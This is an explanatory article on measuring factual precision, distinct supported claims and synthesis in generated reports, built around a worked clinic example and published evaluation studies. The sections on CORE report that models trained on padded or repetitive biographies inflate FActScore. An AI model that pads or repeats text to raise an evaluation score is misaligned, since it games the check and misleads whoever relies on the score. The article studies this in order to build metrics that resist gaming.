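For step 5, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a language model to label one claim at a time as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, given the question, a reference answer and the retrieved evidence. The last three labels all count as unsupported. The split between "unverifiable" and "non-factual" is worth copying because it separates a report that goes beyond its sources from one that contradicts them.

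The five-sentence clinic report yields seven claims, all about the clinic in 2024:

| Claim | Sentence | Does another claim entail it? | Do the sources support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1: waits fell from 40 to 30 minutes | S1 | No | Yes |
| c2: weekly visits rose from 200 to 260 | S2 | No | Yes |
| c3: waits fell by ten minutes | S3 | Yes (c1) | Yes |
| c4: waits fell by 25% | S4 | Yes (c1) | Yes |
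| c5: visits rose by 30% | S4 | Yes (c2) | Yes |
| c6: lower demand does not explain the fall in waits | S4 | No | Yes |
| c7: new booking software caused the fall in waits | S5 | No | No |

Six of the seven claims are supported, again assuming that visits fairly measure demand. Step 3 has to compare claims one pair at a time, because comparing c6 with c1 and c2 together would remove it as a duplicate.

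### Why repetition raises the score

The crudest measure omits steps 3 and 4 and counts all seven claims, so S3 adds one to the total even though it only repeats S1.

Repeating supported claims can raise a report's factual precision, the percentage of its claims that the sources support. FActScore, a widely used version that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, breaks a generated biography into short facts, checks each against Wikipedia, and reports the percentage that pass. By this method the clinic report scores 6/7, or 86%. If it restated the fall in waiting times in ten more sentences, each with one supported claim, it would score 16/17, or 94%, even though it would still include the invented software.

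Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested how far padding can raise a FActScore. They gave the language model Mistral-7B extra training on one of two kinds of bad biography. The uninformative kind stated facts true of anybody, such as that the person exists, has a name and can breathe. The repetitive kind restated one easy fact in up to twenty wordings ("is an Indian citizen", "comes from India", "is of Indian origin"). The model's ordinary biographies scored 54.0%, the uninformative ones 83.0% and the repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% after learning to write the uninformative kind.

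Padding can also hide errors. In another test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies and gave each supported claim a 50% chance of being rewritten as a false one. They then added repetitive sentences from the specially trained models. Fewer than ten of these sentences were enough to raise an altered biography's score above the original's.

### How CORE chooses which claims to keep

CORE is a filter that Jiang and colleagues place between extraction and checking. It treats the choice of claims as an optimisation problem. Each claim i has a weight wᵢ, for how much it is worth, and a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the filter keeps the claim and 0 if it drops it. The program then solves:

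Maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ

subject to:

- xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair in which claim i entails claim j or claim j entails claim i
- Σ pᵢxᵢ ≤ 0

The first constraint removes duplicates. If either claim in a pair entails the other, their variables cannot both be 1, so the filter keeps at most one of the claims.

The extractor may produce claims that the document never made, and the second constraint limits how many of these are kept. An evaluator sets p, the minimum share of kept claims that must follow from their source passages. A claim that follows from its passage is faithful and gets pᵢ = p − 1, while an unfaithful claim gets pᵢ = p. With p = 0.8, these values are −0.2 and 0.8, so the filter can keep at most one unfaithful claim for every four faithful ones.

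The simplest weighting gives every claim a weight of 1, so the program keeps as many claims as it can. Jiang and colleagues show a drawback of this with a sentence about someone with "excellent communication and interpersonal skills". An extractor may offer the whole phrase as one claim and each skill as a separate claim. The program then always chooses the two separate claims, because their combined weight is higher. In a chain of claims that runs from "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" down to "Michael Collins was a pilot", every claim has the same weight, so the program may keep the vaguest.

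CORE's other weighting measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only trivial facts about the topic:

w(claim) = −log P(claim | trivial facts about the topic)

A claim that is nearly certain given the trivial facts has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues wrote nine trivial templates, including "is a person", "exists" and "is famous". A model trained to estimate entailment probabilities compares the claim with each template separately, and the filter uses the highest probability. They found this more stable than using all the templates at once. The filter also subtracts a small constant from every weight, which makes the weights of trivial claims negative, so keeping those claims does not increase the total weight.

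With these weights, the filter keeps one large claim instead of its two parts whenever the large claim's probability is lower than the product of the parts' probabilities. This also penalizes hedging by asserting contradictory outcomes, such as that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails. Checked separately, one of these claims is true, so precision is 50%. If the extractor also produces the combined claim "heads and tails", the filter keeps that one because it is so improbable. The combined claim is false, so the text scores zero.

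CORE put the scores for Mistral's biographies in a sensible order: 49.6% for the ordinary ones, 36.2% for the uninformative and 21.9% for the repetitive. It lowered the score for GPT-2's uninformative biographies from 82.2% to 0.68%. The filter can also lower scores for ordinary text. On medical questions, the score for normal answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the factual precision score falls on text they had deliberately made empty. They did not compare the claims CORE selects with a human selection, because people find it hard to agree on a correct factual precision score. Their test is good evidence that CORE resists gaming, but weaker evidence that the number of claims CORE keeps matches the number a careful reader would count, which they were not trying to measure.

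### Four distinct claims or five

In the clinic report, c1 entails c3 and c4, and c2 entails c5. With uniform weights, the filter can keep either c1 alone or both c3 and c4, since neither c3 nor c4 entails the other. It keeps the pair, along with c6, c7 and either c2 or c5, for a total of five claims, four of which are supported.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to c1 and 0.05 to each of c3 and c4. Under the other weighting, using natural logarithms, c1 has a weight of 6.9 and c3 and c4 have a combined weight of 6.0, so the filter keeps c1 rather than c3 and c4. It also keeps c2, the more specific claim, over c5. The total is now four claims (c1, c2, c6 and c7), three of which are supported.

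Neither total is obviously wrong. If a time falls by ten minutes and by 25%, it must fall from 40 minutes to 30, so c3 and c4 together contain exactly what c1 contains. If c3 and c4 were statistically independent, correct probabilities would produce a tie. In practice, the outcome depends on the model's estimates. If the model had assigned c1 a probability of 0.004, c1's weight would have been 5.5, and the filter would have kept c3 and c4 instead and counted five claims.

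A count of distinct claims depends partly on how a document groups its facts, so a difference of one or two claims between short texts means very little. But the count can reliably distinguish a report that makes eighty separate points from one that makes twenty points four times each.

### When the entailment model misses the arithmetic

The working above assumes that the program recognises 40 to 30 as a fall of 25%. If it doesn't, c1 and c4 look unrelated and both survive. The table shows what happens to the 62-word report, assuming that step 5 still checks every claim correctly:

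| Filter | Claims kept | Supported | Precision | Supported claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | 86% | 9.7 |
| Uniform weights | 5 | 4 | 80% | 6.5 |
| Weights that favour c1 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 4.8 |
| Entailment model misses the percentages | 6 | 5 | 83% | 8.1 |
| Entailment model misses all the arithmetic | 7 | 6 | 86% | 9.7 |

Using a filter model that cannot subtract doubles the report's measured information density from 4.8 to 9.7. The assumption about step 5 is realistic because an evaluator may use a small entailment model for the filter and a larger language model for checking, as Jiang and colleagues did. If one model did both and could not subtract, it would fail to remove c3, c4 and c5 as duplicates and then reject all three as unsupported. The supported total would be three, which is correct only by accident, and precision would fall to 3/7.

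Entailment models also make other errors on claim lists. In *DecMetrics*, Huang (2025) tested four existing models on pairs made from Wikipedia summaries, and they classified 89.5% to 94.3% correctly. A model he trained for the purpose reached 99.1%. However, it scored only 83% and 72% on two standard entailment collections, mostly well below the existing models, so it may have learned patterns specific to his synthetic data.

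Huang's Wikipedia test set has equal numbers of positive and negative pairs. In a long report, nearly all pairs are unrelated, so false alarms are the bigger danger. A document with 600 claims has 359,400 ordered pairs. If the model wrongly labels 1% of them as entailment, it creates about 3,600 false duplicates, enough to remove most of the distinct claims from the count. The evaluator therefore needs a shortlist of similar claims here too. The same error rate will also distort the count more for a long document than for a short one.

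Some systems remove duplicates by cosine similarity instead. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) treats two claims as repetitions if their similarity is 0.92 or above. This is quick and suits the paper's short lists, each of which comes from a single sentence. It is a poor choice for a factual report, because Frias found that a sentence and a version with the opposite meaning can score above 0.92. The filter could then delete "waits rose" as a copy of "waits fell". It could also keep both c1 and c4.

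### The count depends on the extractor

Even before any filtering, the total depends on how finely the extraction program splits the text, and there is no smallest unit at which splitting has to stop. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025), a language model splits "The String is a collection of poetry", which most people would call a single fact, into three claims: "String exists", "String is a collection", and "the collection consists of poetry". An evaluator who allowed this throughout would get up to three times as many claims from the same document. Step 4 is partly meant to remove such fragments.

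The finest split is not the best one for checking, either. Lu and colleagues built claims of different sizes by merging small facts in pairs, and found that different checking models were most confident at different sizes. One widely used checker did best on claims that contained two facts. A program they trained to choose the size for each checker raised accuracy by 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the size this way helps fact-checking but complicates counting, because changing the checker could change the number of claims. An evaluator who wants to do both should fix the claim size for counting and regroup the claims separately for checking.

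Making claims self-contained in step 2 has its own side effects. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) examined them in *DNDSCORE*, using several methods of splitting sentences and adding context on biographies written by twelve language models. One sentence about the actor Liam Neeson's role in *Schindler's List* produced six, seven or eight claims depending on the method. The list of eight included an unrequested explanation that "the mid-1990s" refers to the years around 1995.

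Across all the biographies, the methods produced an average of 36 to 45 claims per passage. Wanner and colleagues then applied CORE, and 19 to 25 were left:

| Method | Claims before CORE | Claims after CORE | FActScore before | FActScore after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | 43.5 | 24.0 | 33.0% | 32.3% |
| Split, then add context | 43.5 | 20.9 | 46.0% | 43.5% |
| Add context, then split | 45.5 | 24.1 | 44.6% | 40.9% |
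| Both at once, claims without context | 36.0 | 22.4 | 35.9% | 35.4% |
| Both at once, claims with context | 36.0 | 19.8 | 47.7% | 45.7% |

The filter discarded between 38% and 52% of the claims, but precision changed by less than four points in every row. So on ordinary text, factual precision barely reflects how much the listed claims overlap.

The extractor probably caused much of that overlap, since the biographies were not written to be repetitive. A program can extract both "He gained recognition in the mid-1990s" and "He gained recognition for his role in *Schindler's List* in the mid-1990s" from one sentence, even though the writer didn't repeat anything. The share of claims that a filter removes is therefore a bad measure of a document's redundancy, unless the evaluator first removes duplicates within each sentence and counts only those that remain between sentences.

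The filter also missed some real duplicates. Adding context before splitting repeats the same background in many sentences, and the filter kept several versions of "Dr. Dre was a rapper" because their wording differed slightly.

The table also shows how strongly the extractor affects the checking step. With the same biographies and checker, precision ranged from 33.0% to 47.7%. Much of the rise came from claims that the checker had rejected only because they did not identify "she". Adding context can also cause errors. The checker accepted a claim that the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera had begun his career, then rejected it after the rewriting program added another wrestler's real name. Wanner and colleagues propose giving the checker both versions and instructing it to judge only the short one. This gave the correct result for the claim about the wrestler, but the averages still ranged from 41.5%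 to 61.5% depending on how they prepared the claims.

Added context can also make a false claim displace a true one. Suppose the program rewrites c7 as "New booking software cut waits at the clinic from 40 to 30 minutes in 2024." The new c7 entails c1, c3 and c4 and is more specific than c1, so a filter that favors surprising claims will keep it and drop all three. Of the three remaining claims (the rewritten c7, c2 and c6), only two are supported, and the count of supported claims no longer includes the fall in waiting times. Swapping steps 3 and 5 prevents this by checking every claim first and removing duplicates only among those that pass. This requires roughly twice as many checks if the lists resemble those of Wanner and colleagues, but the extra expense is worthwhile for a count of supported claims.

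### Judging the extractor itself

Since the extractor matters so much, researchers have started to score claim lists directly. Tran and colleagues ask for four properties: each claim makes one assertion, the list covers the meaning of the original, the list includes every name and number in the original, and no two claims are near-paraphrases.

Tran and colleagues use Semantic-F1 to measure how closely extracted claims match a reference list. For each extracted claim, a program finds the most similar reference claim by cosine similarity, and the average of these similarities is the precision. Recall is the same average taken over the reference claims, each matched to its most similar extracted claim. The final score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Tran and colleagues report that earlier comparisons, which gave each language model its own prompt, introduced gaps of up to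 0.14 in Semantic-F1. With one shared prompt, the four models they tested scored between 0.930 and 0.993 on a set of 100 sentences, a spread of 0.063. The wording of the prompt could therefore affect the score more than the choice between a small model that runs on a desktop computer and a large commercial one.

Semantic-F1's designers deliberately let several extracted claims match the same reference claim, so a program that produces five claims where the reference has two loses little or nothing. This is reasonable if the aim is to preserve meaning, but a high score doesn't show that the number of claims is right. The reference lists have weaknesses too. Tran and colleagues built one test set with the same conjunction-splitting logic that their repair program uses, and the references for another came from a simple rule. They warn against drawing general conclusions from the first and use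 the second only for relative comparisons.

Huang's measures come closer to counting distinct claims. Completeness is the probability that the claims taken together entail the original text, and correctness is the share of claims that the original entails. His third measure, semantic entropy, measures variety. A program puts two claims in the same cluster if either entails the other, calculates each cluster's share P of the claims, and computes −Σ P log P. The clinic's seven claims form four clusters: one with c1, c3 and c4, one with c2 and c5, and one each for c6 and c7. With natural logarithms the entropy is 1.28, compared with 1.95 if all seven were distinct. Clustering also avoids having to choose between a count of four and a count of five, because c1 links c3 and c4 in one cluster.

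Entropy is not useful on its own. In Huang's tests, the small model Llama-3.2-3B had an entropy of 2.62, about eight times that of the much larger Qwen3-32B, but only 11% of its claims followed from the original text, compared with 95% for Qwen. It had produced many different claims that were not in the text. A raw count of distinct claims would have ranked it first, which is a good reason to check a sample of extracted claims against the document before comparing them with any source.

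### Claims per 100 words

Several published measures resemble distinct supported claims per 100 words and have names that are easy to confuse with it. The closest is "knowledge density", which *OmniThink* (Xi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines as the number of unique atomic facts divided by the length of the text. The researchers introduced it after noticing that a generated article on AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, repeatedly mentioned that DeepMind had developed it. Knowledge density includes facts whether or not they are supported, so c7 would count in full.

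*Enhancing LLMs via High-Knowledge Data Selection* (2025) uses the same name for a ratio that counts repeated elements every time they occur, so repetition would raise the AlphaFold article's score. *LLM×MapReduce-V2* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the "density of claims" as unique claims divided by all the claims extracted before removing duplicates. For the clinic report this is 4/7, or 57%. This ratio does not depend on text length, so a report could fill half its pages with phrases that make no claim and keep the same score.

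Dividing by word count catches that kind of padding, but information density should not be used to measure quality. In the comparison by Xi and colleagues, two systems built on the same language model had almost equal knowledge density (19.7 and 19.3), but a model judge gave the first 2.4 out of 5 for relevance and the second 4.3. Density also depended far more on the underlying language model than on the method of writing. Systems built on GPT-4o all scored between 19 and 23, while those built on the other three models all scored between 10 and 12.

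The measure also doesn't depend on where a claim came from. S1 and S2 together make two distinct supported claims in 25 words, or 8.0 per 100 words, compared with 4.8 for the full report. A system could therefore get a high score by copying short factual sentences from its sources and adding nothing else.

The measure also gives no extra credit for c6, the one conclusion the report draws from both sources. Without S3, the clinic report would have 51 words and three distinct supported claims. Removing S4 as well would leave 34 words and two claims. Both versions score 5.9 per 100 words, so deleting the synthesis does not change the report's information density.

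## Telling synthesis from restatement and from invention

To credit a synthesis such as c6, an evaluator has to separate it both from claims that one source already makes and from claims that no source supports, such as c7. An entailment test can do this if the evaluator runs it several times on each distinct claim, with different source passages each time:

1. Test the claim against each passage separately. If one passage entails it, the claim is restatement.
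2. If none does, test the claim against all the passages together. If they do not entail it either, the claim is unsupported.
3. If they do, take one passage away and test again. If the claim no longer follows, put the passage back. If it still follows, leave the passage out. Continue until the claim needs every passage that remains.
4. Check that the claim is more than a list of statements that single passages support. If it is, it counts as synthesis.

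c6 follows only if visits are a fair measure of demand. The evaluator can write that assumption down and treat it as one more removable passage. The table also includes a claim that merely joins the two sources.

| Evidence given to the checker | c1: waits fell from 40 to 30 minutes | c6: lower demand does not explain the fall | c7: new software caused the fall | "Waits fell and visits rose" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
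| Source A and the assumption | Yes | No | No | No |
| Source B and the assumption | No | No | No | No |
| Both sources, no assumption | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Both sources and the assumption | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

c6 fails as soon as anything is missing. c7 fails in every row, so there is nothing to remove and it stays unsupported.

The "No" for c6 with Source B and the assumption is a close call, because together they show that demand rose, so lower demand could not explain anything. But c6 also presupposes that waits fell, and only Source A supplies that. A checker that overlooks this presupposition would accept c6 on Source B alone and call it restatement.

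### Removing one passage at a time

With only two passages, removal adds nothing to the earlier tests, because taking one away leaves a passage that has already failed to support the claim alone. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs a model judge to record cross-document support only when no single document supports a claim but two together do, and it does not add a removal step. With thirty passages, removal helps by identifying the two or three that a reader needs to check.

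Duplicates can mislead an evaluator who puts every passage back before removing the next. Suppose a news item, Source C, repeats Source A. Removing either one does no harm because the other remains, so only Source B looks necessary and c6 looks like restatement again. Leaving A out while testing C avoids this error. *CoverSynth* (2026), which generates test sets for search systems, measures the share of evidence units whose removal makes a reader model answer wrongly, and warns that redundant evidence lowers this share.

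*CoverSynth* also cautions that deleting a whole chunk of text and deleting one quotation are different tests. If the clinic's annual report gave both the waiting times and the visit numbers, ten pages apart, c6 would count as restatement when the unit is the document and as synthesis when the unit is the passage. Passages are the better unit for detecting inference, and documents are better for checking whether a report has combined separate publications.

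A long source set needs a shortlist here too. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds one from the report's own citations. For each sentence, a language model identifies the earlier sentences it depends on, and the sentence inherits their citations. In one example, the report cites a source for the statement that solar cells exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories. A later, uncited conclusion that solar farms will need less land inherits that citation, but a claim that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane inherits nothing. In the clinic report, S4 depends on S1 and S2, so if those cite Sources A and B, the shortlist is exactly right. The method can't find a source that the report used but never cited.

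The evaluator should also test the checker on evidence sets with known gaps. *InteGround* (2025) uses four kinds of set: complete, complete with redundant extras, incomplete, and uninformative. The incomplete sets matter most because a checker that accepts a claim on only part of the evidence it needs will misclassify synthesis as restatement.

Some researchers remove sources from the input of the model that wrote the text, then measure how much less likely the model is to produce the same text. This tests what influenced the writing, which can differ from what supports the claim. *ContextCite* (2024), which introduced a widely used version of this method, gives the example of a response containing "He was born in 1990" and "He is 34 years old." The age depends on a source, but the model can work it out from its own previous sentence, so the method may find no source for it. S4 follows from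 S1 and S2 in the same way.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well such methods can tell whether a claim came from the supplied sources or from the model's memory. It scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random claim of one kind above a random claim of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. Removing one source at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.507 on the one model reported. The paper's explanation is that a model can often produce the same value from another source or from memory. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found a related bias in a test set whose makers located evidence by masking parts of a page. The set kept 68% of the questions whose answer appeared once and 37% of those whose answer appeared more than once, though there were only 30 questions of the second kind. To measure synthesis, it is safer to remove passages from the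 checker's evidence than from the writer's.

### Assumptions and background knowledge

c6 also relies on a less visible assumption. Source B never names the clinic, and only knowledge of where the source came from connects its visits to Source A's waits. A checker that receives the bare sentences should therefore reject c6. Giving it each source's title and origin solves this.

The assumption about demand is harder to settle because a backlog could also explain the extra visits. The evaluator can instead test a conditional version of the claim: if visits fairly measure demand, lower demand does not explain the shorter waits. The two sources alone entail this, so the evaluator can record c6 as synthesis under a stated assumption and let readers decide whether to accept the assumption.

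The test wouldn't work if every assumption were allowed. For example, c7 follows if we assume that the clinic installed new booking software and that nothing else could have shortened the waits. A workable rule allows general assumptions, such as that visits usually reflect demand, but not new facts about the particular subject. That the clinic installed the software is a specific claim about it, so it has to come from a source.

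Even a source confirming that the clinic installed the software in January 2024 would establish only the timing, not the cause. Han and colleagues warn that model judges can miss logical leaps when spotting them takes specialist knowledge, so they give the judge guidance written by experts in each field. An evaluator without such guidance can at least pull out every claim with a causal verb and check them by hand.

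A claim may also depend on background knowledge that the sources don't contain. "Waits at the clinic are now below the national average" depends on Source A and a national figure that neither source contains. The sources don't support this claim, even if it is true and useful, and the evaluator should note the missing figure so that someone can look it up. Common arithmetic and ordinary word meanings need no source.

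A model judge may supply the missing fact itself without indicating that it did. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that a ChatGPT-based judge was the most robust method it tested, but cautioned that such judges may rely on their own knowledge instead of the reference text. A simple control is to give the judge the claim without any sources. If the judge still accepts the claim, its verdict with the sources is not evidence that the sources support the claim.

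### When a claim only joins two facts

"Waits fell and visits rose" passes the removal test because it loses support if either source is removed, but it contains no inference. Splitting the text into atomic claims usually reveals this, because each half then matches one source. An extractor may still fail to split a looser version, such as "The clinic combined shorter waits with more visits."

Checking entailment in both directions can catch these cases. A conjunction entails each of its parts, and the parts together entail the conjunction, so a list could replace the sentence without losing information. But c6 does not entail that visits rose, because lower demand would also fail to explain the shorter waits if visits had stayed the same.

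Some claims pass this test but are still trivial. "Visits rose by a larger percentage than waits fell" compares 30% with 25%, which takes both sources and a little inference, but few readers would want to know it. A system could easily inflate its number of syntheses by producing such comparisons in bulk. Fifty percentages from fifty sources allow 1,225 pairwise comparisons, and the procedure above would count each one as a correct synthesis. Someone therefore still has to read a sample and judge whether the conclusions bear on the user's question.

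### Why copying looks faithful

A sentence that departs from its sources may be synthesis or error, and many common scores do not distinguish the two. In summarisation research, a summary is faithful if the source supports what it states, which is easy to achieve by copying. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) found in *Faithful or Extractive?* that the models that copied more also scored higher on three automatic faithfulness measures. They then divided the training examples of two collections into quarters by coverage, trained a separate model on each quarter, and asked people whether 200 summaries from each model were faithful.

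| Training examples | News: coverage | News: judged faithful | How-to articles: coverage | How-to articles: judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% | 81.3% | 67.8% |
| Next quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | 85.3% | 76.2% |
| Next quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | 87.6% | 80.4% |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% | 90.2% | 91.1% |

These models form a control curve, which shows the faithfulness to expect from copying alone. A system's "effective faithfulness" is the difference between its score and the curve at the same coverage. On the news collection, a training method that discards hard-to-fit examples raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised coverage from 76.1% to 79.6%. A straight line between the two nearest control models gives about 87.8% faithfulness at that coverage, so the apparent improvement came from copying. A program that picked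 the least copied summary it classified as faithful reached 84.2% faithfulness at 64.6% coverage, about 2.5 points above the curve.

Summaries could also be faithful with less copying. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgments to choose among the four models' summaries, 98% of the chosen news summaries were faithful, with a coverage of only 63.6%.

More recent work suggests that the trade-off persists in larger models. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, compared six models' answers to 839 questions and found fewer unsupported statements where coverage and density were higher. They also tested a method that rearranges source material by selecting relevant sentences and putting them in a new order. It had the highest average faithfulness for three of four models, according to two automatic checkers. For DeepSeek-V3, the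 largest, it scored 91.0, against 71.9 and 74.6 for two ordinary ways of prompting.

*GenerationPrograms* (2025) likewise found that extractive summaries were the most faithful, while freely worded ones came closer to the reference answers. *BLooP* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to reuse word pairs from the source. The resulting summaries were more faithful but contained less new wording. Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help, and Yuan and Zhang (2025) report in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* that giving reasoning models a larger budget can even reduce factual consistency. All four papers predate the newest models, so they are better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its current size.

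Part of the trade-off is unavoidable, since a copied sentence follows from its source and any rewording can introduce a mistake. The automatic checkers may account for another part. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* found that some checkers' scores change more after harmless edits than after factual corrections. The checkers cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people in the 2021 experiment also judged the summaries that copied less to be less faithful.

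Some measures do not distinguish synthesis from invention. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, take the share of a summary's words or word pairs that do not overlap with the source, divide it by the same share for a human-written reference, and cube the result. With word pairs, they treat a ratio above 2 as a high risk of hallucination (invented content). If S1 serves as the reference for the clinic, S4, the synthesis, scores about 28 and S5, the invention, scores about 23. Both are far above the threshold, and the synthesis looks riskier. Katwe and colleagues present the ratio as a screening tool for manual review, which is a reasonable use, but the ratio does not test whether the new content is supported.

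A better measure is calculated only from the claims that no single passage entails, as the share of them that the sources together support. In the clinic report, only c6 and c7 go beyond a single source, and the sources support only c6, so the score is 50%, compared with 75% precision across all four distinct claims. A pure compilation would have no such claims, so it would get no score instead of a perfect one.

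### What benchmarks of synthesis measure

Several recent benchmarks have "synthesis" in their name or stated aims, but a good compilation could do well on them. *DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 96 tasks built from expert survey articles, mostly in computer science. A system receives the works a survey cites and must write its own survey. A model judge then checks the new survey against about 200 items per task, drawn from the original article. A correct mention earns one point, an omission none, and an incorrect mention loses one.

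The items come in groups, and each group has a threshold at which the report gets full marks. For example, if an article lists ten representative methods, covering eight may be enough. The score for a group is min(1, S/θ), where S is the number of points the report earns in that group and θ is the threshold.

The best score on all 96 tasks was 35.5%, from a version of the Qwen3 model that planned the survey, read selected papers in full and wrote one section at a time. GPT-5.2 scored 37.0% with the same workflow, but on only 59 tasks. Zhang and colleagues excluded the other 37 because the model had often referred back to its draft instead of writing out the final text. The original surveys scored 96.1%.

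These scores are low mainly because the systems left out most of what the experts had included. Precision, which measures whether the items a report mentions are correct, was 92.9% for the Qwen3 version and 95.0% for GPT-5.2.

Suppose an expert's article on the clinic produced a group of three items (c1, c2 and c6) with a threshold of two. A report with only S1 and S2 would earn two points and full marks. Adding S4 would not change the score. Neither would adding S5, because the penalty applies only to listed items, and the software is not listed. DeepSynth-Eval also tests organisation by asking for particular categories or comparison tables and checking their contents. Sorting methods into categories can take some inference, but the request already supplies the categories, and many table cells need only one source.

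*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave systems the abstracts of 63 recent papers and asked them to write each paper's related-work section. It extracted essential facts, called nuggets, from the human-written section and measured the share that appeared in the generated one. The best system in the main comparison, OpenAI's DeepResearch, covered 39.2%. The paper's own pipeline covered 30.7% when it searched for papers itself and 52.8% when it was given the important references from the human-written section. Better references helped a great deal, but the pipeline still missed nearly half the facts.

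Nugget coverage is useful evidence of how well a system selects material, which takes skill when the sources run to a million words. It is weaker evidence of how well the system draws inferences. A human-written related-work section may contain real syntheses, such as an observation that no earlier method handles a certain case, but a system gets the same credit for including one as for copying a fact from an abstract. Separate verifiability scores test whether the cited sources support each claim, and a paraphrase can pass that test too.

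Benchmark designers could fix much of this by running the source-removal test on the checklist items themselves. They would need to do this only once, and could then report separate scores for items that a single passage supports and items that need several.

### Whether the verdict follows the evidence

Entailment works best when the sources agree. If one trial finds that a drug works and another finds that it does not, strict logic gives no useful conclusion from the pair, because a contradiction entails everything. *From Evidence to Judgment* instructs the judge to ignore conflicts and look only for support. This is fine for locating sources, but it would pass a claim that one document supports and nine contradict.

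In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) tested whether a summary's overall verdict follows the balance of its inputs. They used film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where the correct verdict is roughly the share of positive reviews, and medical reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration, where it comes from a statistical analysis of the trials. Separate programs estimated each summary's verdict.

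On films, GPT-4's verdicts accounted for 81% of the variation in the true scores, against 70% for summaries by the website's staff and at most 61% for the other models. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's longer summaries may have helped. They then shuffled the reviews, which should not change the verdict but often did, though less for GPT-4 than for most models. They also deleted some of the positive or negative reviews, which should move the verdict in proportion, but the models' verdicts moved too little. GPT-4's figure fell to 46%, although this test used only films with mixed reviews, so this is not fully comparable with the 81%.

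For the medical reviews, the researchers removed trials so that the correct conclusion flipped. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 64% on the original sets to 53% on the altered ones. The measurement is rough because the program that read the verdicts agreed with the statistical result for only 69% of the human-written summaries. Accuracy may have dropped because the models had seen the original conclusions in training.

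Later work has found similar weaknesses in newer models, to varying degrees. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles on abortion (one for, one neutral and one against) in every possible order. Its supposedly neutral overviews were closest to whichever article came first, according to an embedding-based score. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), order generally affected reasoning models less than others. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that repeating the same evidence could still change a model's answer, but less so when the model had also seen the opposing side. Repetition in the sources may therefore bias a report's conclusion even if the report repeats nothing.

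*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested two more recent models on pairs of equal and opposite findings. If a model weighs evidence consistently, the effect of both findings together should equal the sum of their separate effects. GPT-5.6 Sol's error was small, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.06, and Claude Opus 5's was moderate, at about 1.43. But the test used beliefs that the models stated when asked, which may not match the conclusions they would write in a long report.

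Counting sources for and against a conclusion is a poor standard when some studies are much better than others. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gives 24 models the harder task of matching expert conclusions from conflicting studies, some of them small or at high risk of bias. An evaluator with access to the research system can adapt the deletion test by fixing the source set, removing the strongest studies on one side, and generating the report again. If the remaining evidence favors the opposite conclusion but the report's conclusion stays the same, the system probably didn't reach it by weighing those sources.

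## Finding repetition inside a document

If a report drew the same sound conclusion in four sections, each instance would pass the tests against its sources, so an evaluator has to compare parts of the report with each other to find the repetition. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* describes a common pattern in which a research system relies on a few sources and reuses their content in several sections, with small changes of phrasing or angle, so the report grows longer without adding much.

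Many tools for finding repetition come from work on training data for language models, where engineers delete duplicate pages from very large collections. The tools are fast, but their standard settings suit whole web pages better than the paragraphs of one report. They also mostly look for shared wording, and a language model can easily repeat a point in different words.

### Identical passages

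A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and identical texts always get the same code. A program can therefore find exact copies by computing a code for each paragraph and looking for repeated codes. *AuthBench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising authors by their writing, first puts the text in lower case and standardises the spaces, so that formatting does not hide a copy. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, also removes punctuation and normalises numbers. Normalising numbers needs care in a factual report, because if every number became the same symbol, "fell from 40 to 30" and "fell from 60 to 50" would count as copies.

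Exact hashing almost never mistakes different passages for identical ones, and it works well where software has pasted the same passage into many records, as happened with the patient narratives in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026). But changing one word in a passage changes its hash completely. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) shows pairs of near-identical web pages whose small, scattered differences make exact matching less effective.

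### Repeated word sequences

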